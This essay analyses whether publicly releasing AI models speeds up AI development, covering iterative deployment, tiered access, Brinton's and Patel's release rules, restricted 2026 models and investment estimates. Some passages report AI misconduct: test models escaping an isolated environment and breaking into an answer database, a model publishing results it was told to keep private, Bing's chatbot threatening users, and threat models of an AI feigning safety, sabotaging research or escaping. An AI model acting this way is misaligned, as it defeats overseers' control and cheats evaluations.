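The company later called this approach iterative deployment. It argued that if AI improves steadily, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AI will instead jump from solving toy problems to changing the world, today's systems are mainly an opportunity to practise caution, which is how OpenAI had treated GPT-2 when it at first held the model back. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", because people's opinion of it depended on which of these futures they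 expected. For a sufficiently risky model, the company said it might give only trusted users access, or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

Alexander pointed out that gradual release doesn't require fast release. A company could release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI, however, was releasing models only months apart. This is a good objection to OpenAI's pace, but not to releasing models in small steps. Someone who accepts it might still want every model released eventually, with longer gaps between them.

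Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that small steps would help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sent him a draft of the 2023 statement, and Soares published his line-by-line replies in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He expected a sharp change in AI that would have almost nothing to do with how companies had deployed earlier systems. He also pointed out that researchers can learn from a model without releasing it, by studying how it works inside. He thought that if capability development paused, there would be many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on.

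OpenAI partly agreed with him about the sharp change. In its statement, the company predicted that even a transition that starts slowly will probably go quickly in its final stages, and it called for developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. Gradual release might therefore prepare people for the early stages, but they would still need a way to slow the last ones.

Other critics, described in the previous section, thought ChatGPT took time away from safety researchers and taught them little. In *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, a 2022 forum discussion, one participant believed that GPT-3 models could already do most of what ChatGPT did, with more effort from the user. Another noted that OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which they considered effectively the same model, only about a week before ChatGPT.

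These critics seem right about researchers, but OpenAI's argument was mostly about everyone else, and very few legislators or voters had ever used an API. People who welcomed the launch said it had weakened a plausible argument that the public wouldn't take the danger seriously until it was too late. They also thought the excitement and investment were bound to come eventually, and were better early, while there was still time to control the technology.

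People can draw the wrong lesson from public failures, though. When Bing's chatbot threatened its users, some people saw a warning about AI, but one commenter feared that others might conclude Microsoft had fixed the problem and there was nothing left to worry about. Later incidents and laws are better evidence of what the public and governments learned.

### Who gets the most capable advisers

Wide access might also prevent a small group from using AI to take power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They see several dangers in such a period, including loss of control to AI and a few people using AI to gain complete control of a country. They think the human takeover would come first, because AI could take over more easily with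 the help of people who already have power.

If only the leaders of AI companies or a few officials can consult superintelligent advisers, everyone else will find it hard to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want as many people as possible to have access, except to particularly dangerous knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon. They also want preparations to start early, because officials may not trust AI advice they have never used, and government purchasing rules may prevent them from using it when they need it most.

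Restricting access to fewer users gives each of them more power. Anyone who proposes doing so has to weigh that danger against the one in the previous section, that having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will be careless.

However, access to a hosted assistant gives users limited power, because the developer can cut them off and may keep its best models for its own research. Wide access gives more people good advice, but if it also speeds up AI development, they will all have less time to act on that advice, which works against what MacAskill and Moorhouse want. They compare faster technological progress to slower human decision-making, and ask readers to imagine the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

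Soares supported sharing the benefits of AGI but thought it reckless to share access early. He expected the first such systems to be able to overpower the rest of the world, and compared equal access to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household". He agreed that access should be wide once the most dangerous period had passed.

The argument that sharing powerful AI systems spreads power among people assumes that the systems do what their users want. If a system is unaligned, its users don't gain control over anything, however many of them there are. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that users in an open market will prefer honest models, which would push companies to build them. That may be optimistic, since people can reward convincing answers that are wrong.

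Altman and Pachocki (2026), two of OpenAI's leaders, made a similar argument about power in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that the future would be safer with power broadly distributed, because more of the world could then help build resilience. By resilience they meant the institutions and systems that help society withstand and recover from disruption, the equivalent of seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests for cars. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which would also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. But they also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needs to catch up, so even they don't treat wide access as a substitute for giving safety work more time.

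### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that faster AI progress brings people closer to losing control. They call AI a "normal technology", as they do electricity and the internet, so they aren't claiming it will be unimportant. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt those applications happen on different timescales, and that adoption is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

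They also think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They advise policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion, meaning the spread of the technology into everyday use. Wide access helps diffusion, so they would count it as part of the solution.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of nonproliferation, which means trying to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, because it depends on a single chokepoint (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). One laboratory can make a capability available to everybody even if all the others withhold it. Resilience spreads the defences across society, so one failure doesn't defeat them all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think those defences are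 adequate today. They believe that governments invest far too little in protection against pandemics and major cyberattacks, and that AI makes these existing risks worse.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the argument about timelines is irrelevant. In the previous section's example, wide access brought the danger point forward by two years. They can accept that figure, but they deny that there is a level of capability at which people lose control, so to them it only means that a useful technology arrives two years early. Evidence about whether ChatGPT sped up AI, or by how much, would therefore neither refute nor support their view.

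Someone who thinks their view is 80% likely to be right should still count a fifth of the harm that acceleration would do if they are wrong. If that harm includes human extinction, a fifth of it may outweigh all the other harms and benefits.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Its writer thinks their policies may be right precisely because AI is so unusual. On this view, the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction and must not slow their own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

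Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their account of the economy useful but remain unconvinced about safety. That doubt is reasonable, because slow adoption across the economy doesn't mean slow adoption everywhere. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system and retrain its staff, but an AI lab can use its own model for research on the day it finishes training, even with no outside customers. If such use speeds up research enough, AI could advance very quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy is still learning to use older models.

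## Proposals for equal access and for tiered access

A laboratory that withholds a model from its customers can still use it for research, and some people consider that private head start more dangerous than a public launch. They would make laboratories share their best models or stop using them. Others would let access depend on what a model can do and who wants to use it. Both groups think the choice between releasing a model and withholding it is too simple.

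### The danger of a private lead

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how danger could build up inside a company before an AI is released. The company finishes a new AI and uses it to build a stronger successor. If the new AI is unaligned and does most of the research, it can shape the successor's goals. Even if the successor could take over only once the public was using it, a safety check just before its release would come too late, because an AI that capable might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to keep it private, or escape. The writer concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

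METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that tests before release do not protect against a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company while only employees are using it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that made this worry more concrete, both involving models the public had never had access to. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database containing the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Another model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on the internet.

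The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader case against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies usually announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to hide the first AGI for longer, for fear of a backlash, a government shutdown and faster competitors. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an unaligned system that these people believed to be aligned. If it really was aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

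Kokotajlo proposed remedies short of a public launch. He wanted companies to publish their internal models' benchmark results once these passed a set level, along with their reasons for thinking the models safe. He also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a company was still using internally. That is far fewer people than the public, but 500 times as many as the 20 or so partners who first received GPT-5.6 Sol. He estimated that these measures would multiply the brainpower devoted to studying the models and checking the companies' safety arguments by 10 to 1,000.

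One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that publicity would spread power. The commenter argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, and that a government that understood this would take control of the choice. This is a serious problem for the part of the argument about power, but it matters less for the part about safety, because outside researchers can find a fault in a model without having any say in its goals.

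A bigger difficulty is that openness may speed up rivals. Kokotajlo used to think so, but he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that secrecy wouldn't stop foreign governments from finding out. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is weaker for competing American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the project. Published results and access to the models could therefore help the companies that are behind catch up.

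*Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that faster AI research by others is "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, partly because it reduces the leading company's lead, but guesses that the benefits are larger. The post doesn't estimate the size of either. Losing a six-month lead matters much more if the company would have spent that time on safety work than if it would have spent it building the next model.

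### Brinton's rule

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (November 2026), Brinton proposed allowing laboratories to use only publicly released models in their own research. He thinks the delay between internal use and release hides progress from the public and intensifies the race between companies for no good reason. He doesn't claim that the rule alone would be enough to control the pace of AI. He thinks its advantages are that it's clear, wouldn't ruin the laboratories' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

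Brinton measured the release gap with a chart from METR's report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The chart gives scores for internal and public Claude models on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. For each day from late February to late September 2026, he compared the capabilities available inside the company with those available to the public. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 when he accounted for a period in which the public lost access to Claude Fable.

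An average like this can hide large swings. If a company keeps a model internal for 100 days while it is 10 points better than anything public, then releases it and has nothing better for the next 100 days, the average gap is 5 points, even though the company was 10 points ahead for half the time. The chart also dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If a small research team had a model earlier, that team's lead over the public was larger than the chart shows.

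A five-point lead represents less time when the index is rising faster, so converting it into months would require the AECI's growth rate over the same period. A rate from another index might not apply. The dates of one model family give a more direct answer. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic first deployed a version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a newer and stronger model, is dated 9 June, when the company was opening Fable 5 to the public. For most kinds of work, the public waited about three and a half months (105 days) for a model as good as the one Anthropic's staff already had. The wait was longer in cybersecurity and biology, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of that work.

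If a laboratory kept its release schedule under the rule, it would have to wait the whole 105 days before using a new model for research. It could avoid this delay by releasing the model as soon as training finished.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026), the podcaster who had interviewed Sutskever, suggested a version that is harder to get around. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a laboratory couldn't use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days before the laboratory could use it this way. The table shows how many days must pass under each rule before a model may help build its successor, if the company would normally release the model 105 days after it was ready.

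| Rule | Company releases after 105 days | Company releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Public release before research use | 105 | 0 |
| 90-day waiting period | 90 | 90 |
| 90 days of public use before research use | 195 | 90 |

Brinton's rule gives a company that fears its competitors a strong reason to release at once and cut short its safety testing, so it might speed up releases more than it slows research. That could satisfy people who mainly fear a private lead, but people who think public access speeds up AI would see stronger models reach everyone sooner. Patel's version guarantees a 90-day wait, whatever the company does. Researchers could still make progress during the wait by using the previous public model, and would lose only the extra help that the new one could have given.

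Some companies might prefer not to release their models at all. Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), suggests that ever more capable releases could become very unpopular as AI starts to automate office jobs, and that companies might fear a strong government reaction. If so, a rule that tied research use to release would slow them considerably.

Either rule would also need to define release, because a company could technically release a model at a price nobody would pay, or limit each customer to a few messages a day. A rule about research use doesn't cover testing, so it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which models carried out while being tested.

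OpenAI works in the opposite order. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company says its new requirements slow down releases, which on its own would widen the gap between employees' and customers' access, but it has also paused some internal training. One reason to give employees access first is that they can watch a new model closely and learn whether it is aligned. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives this some weight but favors trying a model first on something less consequential than AI research.

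Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, wanted to go further than Brinton. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should never use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He claimed that the frontier then couldn't advance "by definition". This doesn't follow, because a laboratory in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then be barred from using its new model for frontier research, but the laboratory it had overtaken could use that model to do the same. The frontier would keep advancing as the lead changed hands. Howard's rule would prevent one company from getting far ahead, which is a different goal from slowing AI down.

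The principle in Brinton's title also seems too broad. In AdamYedidia's summary of Patel's version, releasing a powerful model is risky but letting it build its successor is riskier, so a company that won't take the smaller risk shouldn't take the larger one. This makes sense when the danger comes from the model itself rather than from its users. But a model that could help design a biological weapon might be far too dangerous to give to millions of strangers and still fairly safe with a few hundred employees whom the company knows and monitors. A company could reasonably keep such a model from the public while using it to write code.

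### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain start from that difference between users. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers:

- AI for Learning is for students, teachers and anyone who wants to understand the technology. Developers deliberately limit what these systems can do. People can use them anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
- AI for Exploration is for researchers, software developers and businesses. These systems are substantially more capable but still below the frontier. The more capable ones may require users to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
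- Full-Scale Frontier AI is for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. They reach it through a hosted service that records what they do and can cut them off, and nobody can download the weights.

Four things determine a system's tier: its capability, how far it can act without supervision, how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. Each gives a number from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

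T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage and safety)

A model with only moderate general ability would therefore belong in the top tier if it could acquire resources or create other agents by itself. A developer also can't get a frontier model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

Toh and Jain combine the tiers with a capability ceiling, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Below the ceiling, permitted access narrows as capability, autonomy and possible harm increase, and widens with demonstrated safety. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to certify the tiers, because nobody checks developers who classify their own products. But they don't say what test scores should separate one tier from the next, so a regulator would still have to make the hardest decisions.

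The scheme would end wide access to the best assistants. Toh and Jain put systems with advanced reasoning, coding and planning in the top tier, which would probably include the leading coding agents that anyone can now sign up for. This would keep many people from using those agents to speed up AI research, but only as a side effect. Toh and Jain would test for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, persuasion, and self-replication, but not for the ability to help with AI research. A company that builds AI could presumably still qualify as a vetted organisation.

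The tiers also do little to limit a developer's private lead, because they govern only who outside the developer may use a system. Only the ceiling would restrain what the developer does with its own models. Toh and Jain admit that limiting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, but they think broad access to the middle tier, and supervised access to the top tier for researchers and auditors, would keep that concentration manageable. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish regardless.

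### The restricted models of 2026

Companies began to apply their own tiers in 2026. On 16 April OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biotechnology and the life sciences, and offered it only to organisations with strict internal controls. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, drawing on a report in *TIME*, said the model was considerably better than OpenAI's public models at chemistry, biology and experimental design. The same month, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including American government agencies and private companies, which used it to find and fix security flaws.

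These restrictions are meant to prevent attacks with biological weapons and on computer systems. In both fields, harmful work can look almost the same as useful work. A request to find a weakness in a program could come from its owner or from a thief, and research on how a virus spreads could help a vaccine developer or a terrorist. Companies used to have their chatbots refuse everybody, which frustrated legitimate researchers. Restricted programmes give some of those researchers the help they need. However, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy institute, told *TIME* that it's harder to decide who counts as legitimate outside the United States.

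Restricting access may provide only short-lived protection. Vesti.bg cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models have usually trailed the best proprietary ones by three to seven months. It also mentions reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that cyber capabilities would spread, and argued that defenders therefore needed better tools early. On that view, a restricted programme is useful because it gives defenders a head start, even if attackers eventually get the same capability.

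OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by function. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI sold more widely refuses advanced cyber requests but still helps with other work. This matters for the pace of AI development because customers could get help training a neural network without the cyber functions. Anthropic kept the whole of Mythos Preview from the public, so AI researchers outside the programme couldn't use it at all.

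The published reasons for these three restrictions don't include slowing down AI research, but Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude Fable 5 do. Anthropic gave the model classifiers, programs that check requests and responses for certain topics, to detect attempts to accelerate frontier AI development as well as work on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a classifier detects one of these topics, an older Opus model takes over. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI in general, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. In particular, it didn't want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards.

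The first version of the AI-research safeguard made Fable 5 give worse answers without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found it "shockingly hostile". The newsletter says Anthropic was probably worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible within days, but defended the restriction itself. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers might block harmless requests more often while it refined the system.

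Anthropic had a commercial interest in this restriction, since its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The stated concern about safety may still be sincere, but the same rule would suit a company that cared only about its market share. The restriction probably has a limited effect on the overall pace of AI development. The classifiers target a narrow range of work, such as building the systems that pre-train a large model, spreading training across many computers, or designing AI chips. Anthropic says they shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. A graduate student can mostly still get help with her training code, and Anthropic's largest rivals have strong models of their own.

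The restriction did not slow research inside Anthropic, where employees were using Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, in their own work. It also reveals a loophole in Brinton's rule. Anthropic had nominally released the model to everyone, so the rule might have allowed its researchers to use it freely. But the public couldn't use it for frontier AI development, the work in which Brinton wants to remove the laboratories' advantage. To close the loophole, a law would have to require companies to offer the public the same help with AI research that their own staff receive. That would remove the only safeguard among these releases meant to keep AI assistants from speeding up the race.

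## How much public release adds to investment and competition

A popular assistant can speed up AI development by bringing in money for chips and researchers. Customers pay for the assistant, and its success persuades investors and rival companies to spend more on AI. Some of this would happen without a public release, because investors backed AI laboratories before the public had heard of them. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile of the company for *TIME*, reports that OpenAI had signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft by 2020, and that Sam Bankman-Fried's firm FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX made that investment before Claude went on sale. A release is responsible only for how much it increases such investments or how much sooner it brings them in.

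### Ten billion dollars from ChatGPT

In early 2023, a commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains models on people's rankings. Christiano had worked on RLHF as safety research, and the commenter complained that it had made chatbots good enough to sell.

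Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have learned how capable the models were soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He said it would make more sense to ask how much investment the launch had moved forward, and by how long.

The commenter explained the figure by estimating that total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200–500 billion. This might vary by 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would therefore need to account for 8–20% of the $50–125 billion that depended on products, which the commenter found plausible for the most successful AI product ever. Another participant in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raised an estimate of ChatGPT's effect by half after seeing UBS's estimate that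 it had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

Once Christiano realised how broadly the commenter was defining AI investment, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. He guessed that this could bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the launch as a whole, including its other effects, would bring AGI one to four weeks closer.

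The commenter estimated eight to 16 weeks. The money that followed ChatGPT seemed more likely than most AI investment to go directly into building AGI, so the commenter gave each dollar three to five times as much weight. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The commenter added the rest because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than this, and because they expected new investment to attract still more.

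The $200–500 billion was itself a guess. A third participant calculated that a company investing $50 billion a year could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, which seemed far too many for firms with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. This participant thought all the big technology companies together had invested about $50 billion. Adding the $100 billion that the first commenter assumed start-ups received would make ChatGPT's $10 billion nearly 7% of the total.

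### Three to five months from a rival

Another estimate from 2023 is much larger, but it is about the effect of a competitor's existence. A commenter on a post about reducing AI risk guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. Most of this estimate rested on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The commenter called the numbers vague and gave no evidence of what OpenAI had been reacting to.

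The post's writer objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't necessarily bring transformative AI forward by as many months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and the leading laboratories already had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later. The commenter replied that the effects compound because an early release brings investment and talent sooner, so transformative AI could be brought forward by more months than the product was. The writer doubted this because other releases would almost certainly have attracted the same money and people eventually, and getting them all three months sooner shouldn't bring transformative AI forward by more than three months in total.

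This objection seems right unless early investment makes later investment grow faster. If so, how many months early a product came out is a rough upper limit on the time lost, and most of the three to five months is an estimate of that limit.

The two estimates can't be averaged or used to check each other, because Christiano was estimating the effect of one launch in a world where Anthropic already existed, while the other commenter was estimating Anthropic's effect on everything OpenAI did. Anthropic had no public product when ChatGPT launched, so if OpenAI did hurry because of Anthropic, a company can intensify the race while keeping its model private.

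### How long an increase lasts

People who agree about the extra investment can disagree so much about the time because the effect depends on how long the increase lasts. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the present level of investment, and progress is exactly proportional to investment. If ChatGPT raises investment by 2% for one year, researchers do an extra 2% of a year's work, and dangerous AI arrives about seven days sooner. With a 5% increase, it arrives about 18 days sooner. If the increase lasts for the whole period, the ten years shrink to 10/1.02 or 10/1.05 years, which is about ten weeks shorter at 2% and nearly six months shorter at 5%.

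Each extra dollar may also buy less progress than the last. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of spending, so that doubling the pace takes four times the money, a 5% increase in spending speeds up progress by only about 2.5%. The table gives the days saved by a 2–5% increase under each assumption.

| How long the extra investment lasts | Progress proportional to investment | Progress follows the square root |
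|---|---|---|
| One year | 7–18 days | 4–9 days |
| It halves every year | 15–36 days | 7–18 days |
| The whole ten years | 72–174 days | 36–88 days |

How long the increase lasts matters more than anything else in the table. A permanent increase saves about ten times as much time as one that lasts a year, while changing from proportional to square-root returns only halves the time saved. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public as ChatGPT, the increase lasted only the three and a half months between their launches. That saves two to five days, even with proportional returns.

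The table leaves out the growth of investment. Suppose spending would double every year without the launch, and AI becomes dangerous when spending reaches a certain scale. A launch that permanently raises spending 5% above that path brings that point forward by ln(1.05)/ln(2) years, or 26 days. A 2% increase brings it forward by ten days. These results are close to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks, though he didn't say how he calculated it.

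A launch can still speed up AI development by months if it makes spending grow faster, rather than just raising its level. This could happen if sales of one model pay for a better one, which then sells more.

### The money in 2026

Anthropic's sales have grown fast enough to matter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter.

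Anthropic has grown faster than the rest of the industry. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. He expected this growth to slow if Anthropic had been growing mainly by taking customers from OpenAI.

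The largest technology companies are spending even more. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026 on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

These companies could have paid for most of this without selling any AI. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report on their accounts, the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion in cash. Much of that cash comes from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. But having the money doesn't explain why they chose to spend it on AI. Their investment rose by 93% in a year, while their cash from operations rose by only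 24%, and Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. They presumably expect a great many people and businesses to pay for AI.

It isn't clear how long the spending will continue. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. The customers seemed more committed, as none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budgets. Bank of America estimates that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

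This evidence doesn't show how much of the spending ChatGPT caused. Its launch may have started a cycle of sales and investment that would otherwise have begun much later, or businesses might have paid for AI as soon as it could do useful work, regardless of when the public first saw a chatbot. Anthropic's growth in 2026 fits the second explanation better, because Futurum Group attributes it mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, a coding agent. Nobody could have sold an agent that good in 2022, so a six-month delay to ChatGPT might have made little difference to Anthropic's sales four years later.

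A company that stopped selling its assistants now would lose revenue that already pays for research. So the first public chatbot could have sped up AI development by only weeks, even if public sales have since become an important source of money for it.

### Who the customers are

Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* says most revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token they use, while individuals can take out monthly subscriptions. Financial Express reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $8 billion.

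Free users, though, cost money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million, or about 7%, of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Some free users later subscribe, and others recommend Claude at work, so free access may eventually pay for itself.

A company like Anthropic could therefore close its public chatbot, sell only to vetted businesses, and keep most of its revenue. This makes revenue a weaker argument for restricting access than total sales suggest. However, some large customers probably use Claude in products they sell to the public, and the company would lose more revenue if the restrictions also covered those products. The share of revenue that comes from businesses may also be quite different at a company whose main product is a chatbot.

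### What the money buys

Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that serves its customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that partner fees and marketing reduce this to 66 cents. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude.

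Investors have given Anthropic far more money than customers have, but it hasn't yet spent most of the investors' money. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference is about $9 billion, while its revenue since the start of 2023 came to about $21 billion, so by this rough estimate customers have paid for more of Anthropic's work so far than investors have.

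This will change if Anthropic buys all the computing it has signed up for. Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz both put its commitments at roughly $800 billion, although The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that some agreements are conditional and the final cost could be lower. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic was earning in the second quarter. It's hard to see how a company without paying customers could persuade suppliers to sign such contracts. Some suppliers are also investors. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services.

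A laboratory that kept its models private would have to find other funding. Google could pay for its research from advertising, and a government might fund a laboratory for military reasons. Anthropic would probably be much smaller if it had never released a model. It had about 50 employees when it finished the first Claude and around 500 two years later, and its sales since then have been many times larger than the money it raised from investors before it had a product.

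However, money can't buy more chips than the factories make. Anthropic says its customers consistently want more computing power than it has. Todd found that the price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. When chips are this scarce, a company that spends more may only take chips from other buyers and drive up the price. The extra demand gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories, but that takes years. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so money from today's customers mostly affects the models of the following year or later.

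Selling an assistant can slow a company's research in the short term, because serving customers takes chips that researchers could have used. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, about a quarter of Anthropic's computing spending went to serving customers. If a company stopped selling, it could use those chips for research until it could no longer pay for them.

When a company gets more chips, its models can improve quickly for a time. Todd thought that an unusually large increase in training computing might explain why Claude Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier models, but that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing training computing at that rate. If companies also need more and more computing for each improvement, the square-root column in the table may be more accurate than the proportional one.

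### What happened when Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic held back its first model to avoid a race. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

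Perrigo writes that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic decided to hold Claude back. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months. The company was unsure how safe the technology was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". Claude came out in March 2023, according to NDTV.

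Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude cannot have postponed the public race by much more than three months, because ChatGPT then started it. If an earlier Claude would have raised investment by the same 2–5% as ChatGPT, and progress is proportional to investment, the three-month wait slowed progress by two to five days. The effect may have been smaller, since a release by a start-up with 50 employees might not have caused as much excitement. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected it was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

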